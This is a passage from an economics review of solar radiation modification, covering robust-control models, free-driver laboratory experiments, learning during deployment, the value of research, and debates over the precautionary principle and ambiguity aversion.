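In the one-country example, the opponent could instead raise the loss from each unit of remaining warming from 7 to 7 + k, with a penalty of θk²/2. The opponent would choose k = (10 − g)/θ, and so would do less harm if the planner used more SRM. The table compares the two kinds of doubt and shows what happens when the planner has both.

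| θ | SRM with doubt about side effects | SRM with doubt about climate damage | SRM with doubt about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no doubt) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 4.7 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 8.5 | 4.9 |

With both kinds of doubt, the best amount of SRM is (4θ + 10)/(θ + 2), which approaches 5 units as θ falls. At 5 units, the planner is equally exposed to mistakes about side effects and about warming. Doubt raises SRM here because she would otherwise offset only 4 of the 10 units. If she would otherwise offset 7, the same doubts would lower SRM towards 5. Robust control can therefore lead to more or less SRM, depending on how much she would use without these doubts.

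In their work on ordinary climate policy, Barnett and colleagues let the planner doubt more parts of the model. She decides how much to emit and how much to invest in capital and in research on clean technology, but she cannot use SRM. She can doubt the productivity of investment, the response of temperature to emissions, the economic damage from warming, and the chance that research succeeds. Barnett and colleagues introduce these doubts one at a time and then all together to see which affects the policy most. They also treat misspecification separately from ambiguity about which known model is right.

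They find that greater uncertainty about the chance of a breakthrough can increase spending on research. This uncertainty makes the investment less attractive. But a breakthrough would end carbon emissions from production and so remove a major source of uncertainty, and a planner who dislikes uncertainty values this more. The second effect is stronger over a range of moderate aversion to uncertainty, while the first is stronger when aversion is extreme.

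SRM has only part of this advantage, because it would reduce exposure to an unknown climate sensitivity but add unknowns of its own. A robust-control study of SRM that followed Barnett and colleagues' approach would report separate results for doubt about climate sensitivity, climate damage, cooling efficacy and side effects. It would also report the probabilities the planner is in effect using, as the middle column of the first table does in simple form, so that readers could see whether the planner is being careful or assuming something absurd.

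### The free driver

Even if countries agreed on every probability, they could want different amounts of cooling. With emission cuts, each country tends to leave the cost to others, and the world does too little. SRM could have the opposite problem because it is cheap. The country that wants the most cooling can provide it alone, and no other country can undo it. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman called such a country the *free driver*.

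*Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024) reviews the models that followed. In Weitzman's model, SRM costs nothing and each country's loss grows in proportion to how far the temperature is from that country's ideal. SRM is a public good for a country until the planet cools to that country's ideal temperature, and a public bad after that. The country with the coolest ideal sets the temperature for everyone. Weitzman proposed an international voting rule to prevent this, but doubted that enough countries would agree to be bound by it.

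Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, ran the first laboratory test of the idea, with 144 students in Bologna. The students worked in pairs, and each pair acted as one country in a world of six. In each round, a country received

150 − 4|g| − 10|G − G*|

where *g* is its own SRM, *G* is the world total and *G\** is its ideal total. Two countries had an ideal of 2, two of 6 and two of 10. Each unit of SRM costs 4 and brings a country 10 closer to its ideal in payoff terms, so the countries with an ideal of 10 should continue until the total is 10. The best total for the group is 6. The instructions did not mention the climate.

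The average total was 9.8, and the group earned 82% of the possible maximum. The two countries that wanted the most SRM supplied 86% of it. In *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in Wyoming with 192 students in groups of three who could not talk to each other. The average total was 10.01, and the best total was again 6. The player who wanted the most SRM supplied a smaller share, about 64%, because the others also contributed. When players had unequal budgets, the average total fell to 9.15.

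Some players in both experiments could also undo SRM, as a country might by releasing substances that warm the planet. In Bologna, this brought the average total down to 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but the group's earnings fell to 34% of the maximum. The total varied widely from round to round. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, at or below zero in about 23%, and at or above 15 in about 16%. Abatayo and colleagues found that these misses cost twice as much as the effort players wasted working against each other. Every player knew exactly what a unit of SRM would do, so the only uncertainty was what the others would choose.

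The payoff formula also suggests that caution about side effects would lower total SRM only if the free driver were cautious too. If doubts lowered every other country's ideal total to 2, the free driver would still gain by raising the total to 10. Hot countries might be the last to give up SRM, since they tend to gain most from cooling.

### How groups respond to uncertain SRM

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, used a game to test how uncertainty about SRM itself changes behaviour. Players faced a shared climate threat, and the treatments varied how much damage SRM could prevent and how certain its effects were. Players generally cooperated more on emission cuts when SRM was an option, but they cut significantly less as SRM became more effective and less uncertain. Those who would benefit most from SRM tended to cut less, while those vulnerable to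 it cut more, which reduced the role of SRM.

An earlier experiment shows in more detail how this can happen. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, put 104 people into groups of four with 200 tokens between them. Each token a member gave up for emission cuts protected 1% of every member's remaining tokens, so 100 tokens protected everything. For 48 of the people, if their group gave up fewer than 100 tokens, any one member could deploy SRM at no cost. SRM then saved everyone's remaining tokens with a known probability *p*, and otherwise everyone lost them all. The other 56 people played without the SRM option.

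After a group has given *X* tokens, its members are guaranteed to keep *X*% of what they have left. A member who cares only about the average payoff should therefore deploy SRM if *p* is above *X*/100. The theory predicts that nobody gives anything when *p* is 0.9, and generally nobody does at 0.5, because members expect to rely on SRM. At 0.3 and 0.1, it predicts contributions of 40 to 50 tokens, the same as without SRM.

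| Chance that SRM works | Average tokens given | Groups that reached 100 | Members who chose SRM when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SRM option | 78 | 8% | – |
| 0.9 | 65 | 8% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 93 | 36% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 92 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 39% | 7% |

People gave more when risky SRM was available, which contradicts the common worry that SRM would weaken emission cuts. They gave less only when SRM had a 90% chance of working, and that difference was not statistically significant. The response was far from gradual, since people gave about the same amount whether the chance was 10% or 50%.

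The researchers suggest that people gave more because they feared somebody else would deploy SRM. The last column supports this explanation. If 7% of members choose SRM independently, the chance that at least one person in a group of four does so is about 25%. About a quarter of the groups that missed the target would then take a gamble with a 90% chance of losing everything, even though few members chose it.

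Players in the 2023 experiment knew the odds, so they faced risk rather than ambiguity. An experiment by Andrews and others (2022), which Heyen and Tavoni describe, comes closer to ambiguity. Four "citizens" contributed towards avoiding a disaster, and a fifth player decided whether to use SRM, which had between a 10% and a 90% chance of working. The citizens knew whether the fifth player had used SRM, but not its chance of success or whether it had worked. They did not reduce their contributions below the level needed to avoid the disaster. The fifth players still seemed to expect them to, which made some fifth players reluctant to use SRM.

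In both the experiments and the robust-control model, doubts about SRM go with lower emissions, but the reasons differ. A doubtful country in the model cuts emissions because it plans to use less SRM itself, while people in the experiments seem to cut them because they fear that others will use it. The second motive would disappear if an agreement reliably prevented unilateral deployment. It is also uncertain how far either result applies to governments. Governments bargain for years and answer to voters, while the players in the 2023 experiment made private decisions for less than an hour and earned about $20 each.

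### Agreements when the harm is unknown

Some theoretical models have the same mechanism as these experiments. In a two-country model by Moreno-Cruz (2015), which Heyen and Tavoni summarize, a country that would suffer badly from SRM may cut its emissions further to give the other country less reason to deploy it. If the two countries are similar, SRM replaces some of the emissions cuts. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, also find that countries acting separately may cut emissions more or less under the threat of SRM, depending on how much damage the free driver would do.

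The size of the side effects also determines whether the threat of deploying SRM can hold an agreement together. Finus and Furini (2022), in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, study a climate agreement whose members want to stop outsiders from deploying a cheap technology that may cause high collateral damage. According to Heyen and Tavoni, the published version finds that this damage must be large enough to make countries afraid of leaving the agreement, but small enough that the threat to deploy is still believable. Pezzoli and others (2023) find a similar pattern in a model with many regions. When SRM is more harmful, a coalition will use less of it, which makes cold countries more willing to join, but will demand larger emission cuts, which drives away large emitters.

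These models assume that everyone knows how harmful SRM is. If governments know only that the harm lies within a wide range, they cannot tell whether it falls in the middle region where the threat to deploy works. They may also disagree about the harm, so a government that thinks the side effects are mild might sincerely threaten to deploy while its neighbours, who think they are severe, assume it is bluffing. Bas and Mahajan (2020) show that cooperation can also fail if countries cannot reliably detect each other's SRM, since they then do not know whom to punish.

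In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues vary many of the unknowns together. Their model has 155 countries, and a coalition of up to four of them controls the injections. Every coalition includes the United States, China, India or Brazil, which leaves 438,204 possible coalitions. They sample these and vary the climate's physical response, the rules on where the coalition may inject, and the climate each country prefers. In preliminary results from 1,833 scenarios, the loss of world output in 2100 depends most on which major powers belong to the coalition and how far from the equator its people live on average. When members may inject at any latitude, coalitions centred between the equator and 15° north do best, and they keep losses no higher than if warming were limited to 1.5°C by cutting emissions alone.

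## Learning before and during deployment

In the robust-control model, a government's doubts about SRM never change. A real government would learn, either from research beforehand or from the deployment itself, and could then adjust its policy. Being able to learn and adjust can make a trial worthwhile even if SRM does more harm than good on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each decade of SRM brings a net gain of 4 if its side effects are mild and a net loss of 6 if they are severe. The two cases are equally likely, and the planner looks two decades ahead.

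| Plan | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 |
| Deploy for two decades and learn nothing | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Deploy for a decade, then stop if side effects are severe | −1 + ½ × 4 = 1 |
| Do research for a decade, then deploy if side effects are mild | ½ × 4 = 2 |

Research does best here because nobody suffers severe side effects while the planner is learning. But the table assumes that research gives a definite answer. If it gives the right answer with probability *r*, research is worth 5r − 3, which is more than the trial is worth only if *r* is above 80%. The trial's value depends on the planner being able to stop the programme. If there is a chance *q* that the planner cannot end a harmful programme, the trial is worth 1 − 3q, which is negative once *q* exceeds one third.

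### A model of learning by deployment

Meier and Traeger built an integrated assessment model in which the planner learns about SRM by using it. The equations and results described here come from their 2023 working paper. The latest version, dated January 2026, has the same abstract.

Let *m* be the carbon dioxide in the air relative to its pre-industrial level, *T* the warming, and *S* the yearly injection in TgS. Then

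share of output lost = 1 − exp[−ξ₀(exp(ξ₁T) − 1) − dS − a(m − 1)]

The three terms in the square brackets are the damage from warming, the side effects and operating costs of SRM, and the other effects of carbon dioxide, such as ocean acidification. Meier and Traeger's best guess for *d* is 0.1% of world output per TgS. The change in the Earth's energy balance is

F = (η / ln 2) × ln[f₀ + f₁m + f₂S − f₃mⁿS^(1−n)]

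where η is the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The last term is the main cooling effect of the sulphur. With *n* = 0.69, it grows only with the 0.31 power of *S*, so 1 TgS a year gives about 60% as much of this cooling as 5 TgS. Simulations suggest that large droplets become an important problem only above 5 to 10 TgS, so this formula may flatter small programmes.

Without uncertainty, the best injection is

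S = m × [(1 − n)γf₃ / (d + γf₂)]^(1/n)

where γ measures how much economic damage a change in the energy balance does. Doubling *d* cuts this injection by more than half.

Meier and Traeger then add two kinds of uncertainty. *Lasting* uncertainty comes from a series of random shocks. The side-effect loss becomes dS + π, and π changes each decade:

π(next) = ε√S + 0.75π

Here ε is a new shock with an average of zero. The planner sees each deviation and adjusts her forecast, but new shocks keep arriving, so she never learns everything. Similar shocks affect the cooling. A risk-averse planner's best injection is then

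S = m × [(1 − n)(γf₃ − kγ²C) / (d + γf₂ + kN)]^(1/n)

where *k* rises with risk aversion. *N* combines the uncertainty about side effects with the uncertainty about the part of the cooling that grows in proportion to *S*. The correlation appears in

C = x² + 2ρxy + y²

where *x* is the uncertainty about the main cooling term, *y* is the uncertainty about how that cooling interacts with carbon dioxide, and ρ is the correlation between the two. Meier and Traeger give *x* and *y* the same size and set ρ at 0.5, so C is 3x², compared with 2x² if the two were independent.

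A positive ρ therefore counts against SRM. Both kinds of shock in *C* disappear if the planner injects nothing, so their correlation can make SRM riskier but cannot make it work better when the climate is more sensitive. By contrast, SRM can be a better hedge when errors in cooling track errors in warming.

All these terms reduce the injection only slightly. With the published numbers, lasting uncertainty about side effects raises the denominator by less than 0.01%. Shocks ten times as large would raise it by only about half a percent, because the rule squares losses that are already small fractions of output. The shocks also follow a normal distribution, which makes a catastrophic side effect practically impossible.

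*Quickly resolved* uncertainty concerns the cooling coefficient f₃ and the damage *d*, whose true values the planner learns during the first decade of deployment. Meier and Traeger give *d* a standard deviation of 0.05% of output, half its average. For the cooling coefficient alone, and with *n* rounded to 2/3, they find that this uncertainty multiplies the initial injection by

(√(1 + Q²) − Q)³

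*Q* grows with the variance of f₃, risk aversion, climate damage and the amount of carbon dioxide. The factor is 1 when *Q* is zero and falls as *Q* rises. A planner who expects to know more in ten years has a reason to start with less solar radiation modification.

### Starting, adjusting and stopping

Meier and Traeger start the programme in 2050, when the world has warmed by 1.8°C.

| | Moderate climate damage | High climate damage |
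|---|---|---|
| Output lost at 3°C of warming | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Initial injection (TgS a year) | About 5 | About 10 |
| Chance of stopping after a decade | 25% | Nearly 10% |
| Net benefit before learning (share of output) | 0.19% | 0.48% |
| Net benefit after learning | 0.28% | 0.62% |
| Social cost of carbon without SRM | $53 | $100 |
| With SRM and no uncertainty | $38 | $58 |
| With SRM and lasting uncertainty | $40 | $61 |

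Uncertainty reduces the initial injection only slightly, but the planner may change it a lot ten years later. Injections of half or double the initial amount are both quite likely. The chance of stopping depends partly on the assumption that governments continue only if the net benefit exceeds 0.1% of world output, since a smaller gain would not be worth the political opposition.

Most of the rise in net benefit comes from being able to adjust the plan. When Meier and Traeger made the planner keep to her original plan, the benefit in the second decade was 0.21% of output instead of 0.28%, a difference worth more than $70 billion a year. Learning about side effects contributes more to this gain than learning about cooling when climate damage is moderate, and about the same when it is high.

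The prospect of SRM lowers the social cost of carbon by 25 to 40%, even though the programme may fail. If it fails, the social cost of carbon returns to $53, but the world has cut emissions less in the meantime. Meier and Traeger take this as a reason to do research early. Even a perfectly rational planner relaxes emission cuts in the hope that SRM will work, so it helps to find out soon whether that hope is justified.

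The planner in this model is averse to risk but not to ambiguity. She has a single probability distribution for *d*, with a mean of 0.1%. An ambiguity-averse planner would also doubt the mean, and the mean matters far more than the spread. Ambiguity could therefore change the initial programme much more than risk does here, in either direction.

### How fast deployment would teach

The chance of stopping after ten years is useful only if ten years are enough to learn. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021), in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, found that deployment would actually slow learning. The planner in their model watches the global temperature and tries to explain whatever the known effects of carbon dioxide and the oceans do not account for:

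unexplained temperature = feedback × warming − effectiveness × SRM + weather

The feedback determines climate sensitivity. A surprisingly warm year could be due to strong feedback, weak SRM, or chance variation in the weather. If the planner already knew how effective SRM was, the information each year provided about the feedback would be proportional to the square of the warming, so reducing the warming from 2°C to 1°C would cut that information by three-quarters. Because she does not know how effective SRM is, using it also adds noise.

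Kelly and colleagues found that any deployment of reasonable size would slow learning about both climate sensitivity and the effectiveness of SRM, because it would shrink the temperature change and make it harder to distinguish from the weather. Only an unrealistically large deployment would speed up learning. In the median simulation of the best policy, SRM offsets at most 4% of the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The planner uses SRM for its other benefits, even though it slows learning.

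Kelly and colleagues disagree with Meier and Traeger partly because the planners in their models can observe different things. Kelly and colleagues assume that the planner cannot measure the Earth's energy balance directly. If satellites could measure it, a decade might be long enough to learn how much sunlight each tonne of injected material reflects, but not how strongly the surface responds.

Regional effects would probably take longer to detect. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained a statistical classifier to identify which of five injection patterns a simulation used. All five had the same global temperature target, so the classifier had to rely on differences in regional temperature, rainfall and polar sea ice. It could not tell the patterns apart until 8 to 14 years after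 deployment began. Its best accuracy was 87%, compared with 20% for guessing, and no single measurement from a single region gave more than 60%.

A real observer would have a harder task, because the classifier had trained on other runs of the same climate model and nobody has other runs of the real Earth under SRM. MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, found that under a limited deployment, local changes in temperature and rainfall would in many regions still be too small to distinguish from natural variability by 2100. A workshop hosted by the European Space Agency (ESA) concluded that the current global observing system cannot properly monitor SAI.

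A modest increase in the chance of drought could do a lot of damage over a century and still take decades to show up in the records, although some changes too small to detect may also be too small to do much harm. Meier and Traeger's planner gains as much from learning about side effects as from learning about cooling, or more, but side effects probably take longer to detect. Their estimate of the gain from learning is therefore likely to be too high.

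### Lock-in

The longer learning takes, the harder it may be to act on the result. In the simulations that Petchetti and Visioni used, SRM lowers the temperature from 1.5 to 1.0°C above pre-industrial levels over the first ten years. By the time anyone could tell the injection patterns apart, SRM would be offsetting at least half a degree of warming. Meier and Traeger's 5 TgS a year would offset about 1.1°C at the cooling efficacy in the G6-1.5K-SAI runs. Their planner can stop SRM without extra loss from termination shock because damage in their model depends on temperature, not on how fast it changes.

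Lock-in occurs when a programme becomes too expensive or too difficult to end. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, warns that termination shock could make SRM too damaging to stop, and that removing enough carbon dioxide to stop safely could become too expensive. Lock-in can also be political, if companies and agencies that depend on the programme lobby to continue it. A slow phase-out would reduce the physical danger but would not remove this lobby.

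In the opening example, the trial is worth 1 if the planner can always stop and −2 if she never can. Learning that a programme is harmful has no value to a government that must continue it anyway. Lock-in therefore strengthens the case for learning as much as possible before deployment.

### What research is worth

Economists measure the benefit of research by its value of information. Suppose the planner could learn the true state of the world *s* before choosing an action *a*. The most she should pay to do so is

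Σ p(s) × maxₐ V(a, s) − maxₐ Σ p(s) × V(a, s)

where V(a, s) is the value of the action in that state. The first part is what she expects if she can choose the best action for each state, and the second is what she expects if she must choose one action for all of them. In the opening example, knowing the side effects at the start would be worth 4, and knowing them a decade later would be worth 2.

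Harding and colleagues used the DICE model to estimate the value of learning how well SRM offsets climate damage across regions, assuming that the information arrives in a given year without any deployment. Learning this in 2020 would have been worth about $9.3 trillion, and learning it in 2120 about $5 trillion. Reducing the uncertainty by a third by 2030 would be worth $4.5 trillion. Most of the benefit comes from less climate damage rather than cheaper emission cuts. A large research programme would cost around $2 billion, so research is an excellent investment even if the estimates are several times too high. Moreno-Cruz and Keith also found learning valuable in a much simpler model, where modest learning saved about 10% of the cost of climate change.

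Harding and colleagues also estimated the cost of mistaken beliefs about SRM. If a planner believes that SRM can offset all climate damage when it can offset less than half, the loss is around $115 trillion, compared with around $95 trillion for the opposite mistake. In a second test, the planner starts out uncertain and learns the truth in 2050. Extreme over-confidence until then costs $1.9 trillion, while a moratorium on SRM until then costs about $10 trillion.

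The result for the moratorium depends heavily on the range of possibilities the model includes. In this model, SRM always removes at least 45% of climate damage, and its direct side effects are small and fixed. SRM is therefore never simply a bad idea in the model, and a ban is almost bound to look expensive. Adding cases in which it is a bad idea would make over-confidence and early deployment more costly. It could also make research more valuable, because the results could then lead a government to reject SRM altogether.

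Harding and colleagues' treatment of lock-in has a similar weakness. They represent it as a bias towards SRM, which in their second test disappears when the truth becomes known in 2050. Real lock-in would persist even then. They also acknowledge that with many governments instead of one planner, better information could do harm, for example by encouraging one country to deploy alone.

### Why a generation might refuse to know

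A single planner with consistent aims is never worse off with free information, because she can ignore it. *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?* (Quaas, Quaas and colleagues, 2017) examines whether this still holds when the decisions are spread over three generations. Today's generation decides whether to research SRM. Their children decide how far to cut emissions. Their grandchildren experience the resulting climate and decide whether to deploy SRM. The research could show that SRM is safe or that it is harmful. If today's generation does no research, their children can do it, but the results will come too late to inform the children's decision on emissions.

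In this model, research always makes deployment more likely. Children who learn that SRM is safe cut emissions less, so the grandchildren's generation is more likely to need it. Research may also reduce emission cuts on average, but not necessarily, because children who learn that SRM is harmful cut more. Quaas and colleagues show that neither effect is enough to justify refusing research. Today's generation refuses free research only if two further conditions hold.

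People discount the future inconsistently. In an example from Quaas and colleagues, each generation discounts the next one's losses by 2% a year, which multiplies them by 0.55 over 30 years. But when today's generation compares its children with its grandchildren, it discounts the grandchildren's losses by only 0.1% a year, which multiplies them by 0.97 over the same period. It therefore wants its children to care more about the grandchildren than they will.

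An example with invented costs shows the effect. Suppose the children can remove the risk of severe climate damage at a cost of 40. If they do nothing, severe damage costs the next generation 100, or 60 if SRM is safe. Research is equally likely to find SRM safe or harmful.

| What the children know | What they do | Cost as they see it | Cost as today's generation sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Remove the risk | 40 | 40 |
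| SRM is safe | Nothing | 0.55 × 60 = 33 | 0.97 × 60 = 58 |
| SRM is harmful | Remove the risk | 40 | 40 |

With research, the average cost is 36.5 to the children and 49 to today's generation. Without it, the cost is 40 to each. Today's generation therefore prefers to keep the children ignorant, since this is the only way to make them cut emissions.

The other condition is that the children must not react too strongly to bad news. If learning that SRM is harmful led them to cut emissions very sharply, research would lower the expected climate damage overall. Formally, let p(A) be the probability of severe damage after cuts of size *A*. Then refusal requires

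−p‴/p″ < −p″/p′

For the family of functions that Quaas and colleagues study most closely, this holds only if finite spending on cuts can remove the risk completely.

Inconsistent discounting can arise when a society averages the views of people who each discount at a different constant rate, because the average becomes more patient over longer periods. But the conditions that would justify refusing research are still hard to meet, and a government that could bind its successors to emission cuts would have no reason to refuse it.

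The result does not cover every objection. All three generations in the model have the same preferences, and nobody profits from deploying SRM. Quaas and colleagues describe an earlier model by Goeschl and others in which the next generation may be biased in favour of SRM. In that model, today's generation can rationally refuse to develop SRM if the bias is strong and research is costly enough. Political lock-in is closer to this earlier model.

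### What experiments could resolve

The most detailed plan for research before deployment comes from Reflective, a non-profit with a stake in the subject. In SRM360's *Towards a roadmap for sunlight reflection research*, Reflective describes its aim as radically accelerating such research, and it pools donations around the plan's priorities. The scientists it thanks for detailed advice include David Keith, Simone Tilmes and Ewa Bednarz, who all work on SRM. Reflective's *About the roadmap* says the plan is not a case for deployment and leaves out research on governance.

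The table shows the phases, with costs and times from Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*.

| Phase | Main activity | Time | Cost | Estimated cut in uncertainty about cooling efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory work and existing data | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | – |
| 1 | Releases of about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| 2 | About 250 tonnes a day for a season | 4–11 years | $270 million–1.14 billion | About 66% |
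| 3 | Deliberate cooling, with monitoring | Ongoing | Not estimated | – |

The first three phases would take 10 to 22 years. Before each of the last two phases, reviewers would check the evidence against criteria set in advance, much as regulators do in drug trials, and could decide to stop.

Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* explains the percentages. Because differences between the G6-1.5K-SAI models cancel out in their estimates of cooling efficacy, Reflective recombined the results as if the two factors were independent, which widens the range to about 0.14–0.34°C per TgS. It attributes 40% of the variance to droplet size and estimates that the small releases could resolve 60% of that part:

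0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The 60% depends partly on a subjective guess about how much the experiment would reveal about the largest droplets. A 24% cut in the variance narrows the standard deviation by only about 13%. The 66% for Phase 2, which Reflective calls an upper bound, refers instead to the width of the range across models, so the two figures are not comparable. Even perfect knowledge of the droplet layer would not establish how strongly the climate responds to it, which is closely related to climate sensitivity.

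These experiments measure cooling per tonne. Harding and colleagues' estimates of trillions of dollars are for learning how well SRM offsets climate damage across regions, so the experiments would not deliver that value, at least not directly. In Meier and Traeger's terms, they would mainly reduce uncertainty about f₃ and reveal much less about *d*.

O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, accept that small experiments cannot resolve most uncertainties about the large-scale climate, such as the effect on monsoons. They defend the experiments as a way to improve how climate models represent droplets, which would make the models' wider predictions more reliable. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann objected to the British government's plans for field trials, arguing that the trials could not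 resolve the most important questions about global deployment and might develop a technology that someone else would use. O'Loughlin and Visioni reply that this overlooks the experiments' narrower scientific purpose, which addresses the objection about usefulness better than the one about misuse.

The last experiment before deployment would be much smaller than deployment itself. The Phase 2 releases total about 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in a season (0.0125 TgS), which is 1/400 of Meier and Traeger's initial yearly injection, and would not measurably change rainfall or harvests. Yet under Reflective's plan, deliberate cooling can begin only once every remaining uncertainty, including those about impacts, is a low priority. For monsoons, ocean currents and crops, reviewers would have to judge this mostly from climate models, and no experiment of this size could fully reveal the errors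 those models share.

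## The precautionary principle and objections to ambiguity aversion

Governments may have to decide about SRM before anyone can reliably predict its effects on monsoons or harvests. The precautionary principle, a common guide for such decisions, is roughly the idea that a lack of proof is no reason to ignore a serious danger. Some economists reject this principle, and others reject ambiguity aversion as irrational. Some critics of SRM also object to how its supporters compare its risks with those of warming.

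### Weak and strong precaution

Hofbauer (2023), in *Normative Uncertainty in Solar Climate Engineering Research Governance*, notes that the many versions of the precautionary principle tend to share three parts: an activity, a harmful effect it might have, and a remedy. A weak version allows a government to act against a danger before scientists have proved it, while a strong version requires the government to avoid any action that might cause a catastrophe.

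Davies and Vinders (2025) explain in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety* that European Union law is close to the weak version. The EU must survey the scientific evidence on the risks before it decides, but which risks to accept is a political choice. The principle rarely compels caution. In most court cases, a member state has used it to justify a stricter rule than EU policy would normally allow.

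The philosopher Hartzell-Nichols (2012) takes a stronger position in *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management*, arguing that no form of SRM that threatens catastrophe can be an appropriate precaution against climate catastrophe. But doing without SRM may threaten catastrophe too. The table applies a strong rule to the earlier worked example, where the largest possible loss is 10 without SRM and either 7 or 11 with it.

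| Models not ruled out | Worst loss, without and with SRM | Options the rule forbids if a loss of 10 or more is a catastrophe | Options it forbids if only a loss above 10 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms come together | 10 and 11 | Both | SRM |
| Harms come apart | 10 and 7 | Doing without SRM | Neither |
| All four | 10 and 11 | Both | SRM |

In two of the three cases, the rule forbids every option if the threshold is 10 but only SRM if it is slightly higher. A planner could avoid this problem by choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but she would then be using maxmin expected utility.

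Another way out is to find a third option. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine proposes using precaution to veto a path that risks ruin, provided there are viable alternatives. Deep emission cuts look like one. However, Davies and Vinders point out that while a world with low emissions may be safe, a government that relies on reaching it risks other countries not cutting enough. They criticize the European Commission's scientific advisers for examining the risks of SRM but not this risk.

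*Renewing the Precautionary Principle for the Development of Complex System Technologies* defends precaution against the charge that it arbitrarily ignores the benefits a society gives up. It argues that SRM could bring more uncertainty and worse harm than forgoing it would. This defence is coherent, but it requires comparing the two dangers, which the strong rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

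### Harm done and harm allowed

If causing harm were worse than failing to prevent it, a rule could forbid SRM but permit warming. Zeckhauser and Wagner say that errors of commission and omission should count equally in decisions about SRM.

Zeckhauser and Wagner give the example of a cancer patient who could join a trial of a bone-marrow transplant. The transplant adds 4 percentage points to the chance of dying from the treatment itself. If it raises the chance of long-run survival by more than that, say by 10 points or even 6, a patient who wants to live should join. They think people resist this conclusion largely because a harmful action attracts more blame than a harmful failure to act.

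A planner's decision can depend on how much extra weight she gives to harm she causes. If she counts each death from treatment as *k* deaths from the disease, she accepts the trial only if the gain exceeds 4*k* points. She therefore rejects a gain of 6 if *k* is above 1.5, and a gain of 10 if *k* is above 2.5. In the worked example, SRM prevents an average loss of 3 and causes an average loss of 3, so any *k* above 1 counts against it.

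Consent is one reason to doubt the medical comparison. The patient faces both dangers herself and can refuse the treatment. SRM might save ten people in a hot country and kill four elsewhere through drought. Equal weighting counts this as a net gain of six lives, but the four never agreed to it. Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) asks whether the people facing the worst risks would have the most say in whether to accept them. Hofbauer also wants affected groups to take part, because more measurements cannot settle disagreements about values. However, people in low-emission countries never agreed to warming either.

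A government whose country keeps emitting carbon dioxide causes warming, just as a government that injects sulphur causes any resulting drought. Only a country that has emitted very little could say it merely allowed warming to continue.

There is some support for waiting because it is easier to reverse than deployment. A government that waits can still start SRM later and get cooling within months, while one that has used SRM to mask a lot of warming cannot stop quickly without a termination shock. But this advantage shrinks if ice sheets or species disappear during the delay, because later cooling might not bring them back.

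### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

To compare the dangers on both sides, governments need a rule. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. They say Ellsberg's choices look sensible when a person makes a single bet, but lead to absurd behaviour when she receives information and can change her mind.

Their example is an urn in which one third of the balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. A winning bet pays 10, and the gambler uses maxmin expected utility. The table shows the lowest expected payoff of two bets before and after she learns that the drawn ball is not yellow.

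| Bet | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 0 |

At first she prefers "red or yellow", because its chance of winning is known to be two thirds. If she learns that the ball is not yellow, this bet wins only if the ball is red, and the chance of that could be zero, so she wants to switch to black. If she expects to switch, finding out whether the ball is yellow leaves her with "black or yellow", which is worth 3.33 to her at the start. Without that information she would keep a bet worth 6.67, so she would pay up to 3.33 not to be told.

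A planner considering SRM could face the same problem. Suppose models agree that a rain belt has a two-thirds chance of shifting, but disagree on the direction. An irrigation plan that works only if the belt shifts, whether north or south, has a two-thirds chance of success. If research ruled out a shift to the south, the plan's chance of success would be unknown, and she might abandon it. Anticipating this, she might prefer not to fund the research.

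She could instead keep to her original plan whatever she learns, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that past costs would then affect her choices. Suppose the gambler starts with a bet on black or red and can pay to add yellow. At a price of 3 she pays and plans to bet on red, while at a price of 4 she does not pay and plans to bet on black. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she faces the same choice in both cases but chooses differently because of money already spent.

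Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people dislike unknown odds because in ordinary life somebody may be manipulating the odds. This would be a poor reason for caution about ozone, since nobody manipulates the chemistry of droplets, but it might be a better reason for caution about how rival governments would use SRM. They explicitly exclude minimax regret from their criticism.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the gambler does not dislike information itself. If she could bind herself to "red or yellow", the news would do her no harm. She refuses it because it would lead her to break her plan, so she is paying for commitment. He argues that a theory can fully keep only two of these features:

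- complete freedom in how people respond to ambiguity
- later choices that depend only on what can still happen
- plans that people still want to follow after they receive news

Siniscalchi shows that the behaviour is coherent, but this may not reassure voters whose government refuses to learn about monsoons. A government would also find it harder than a gambler to commit to a plan, because its successors can change the policy. Ambiguity aversion could therefore give a government a motive to refuse research, similar to the motive Quaas and colleagues found when generations discount the future inconsistently.

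### What recursive models can repair

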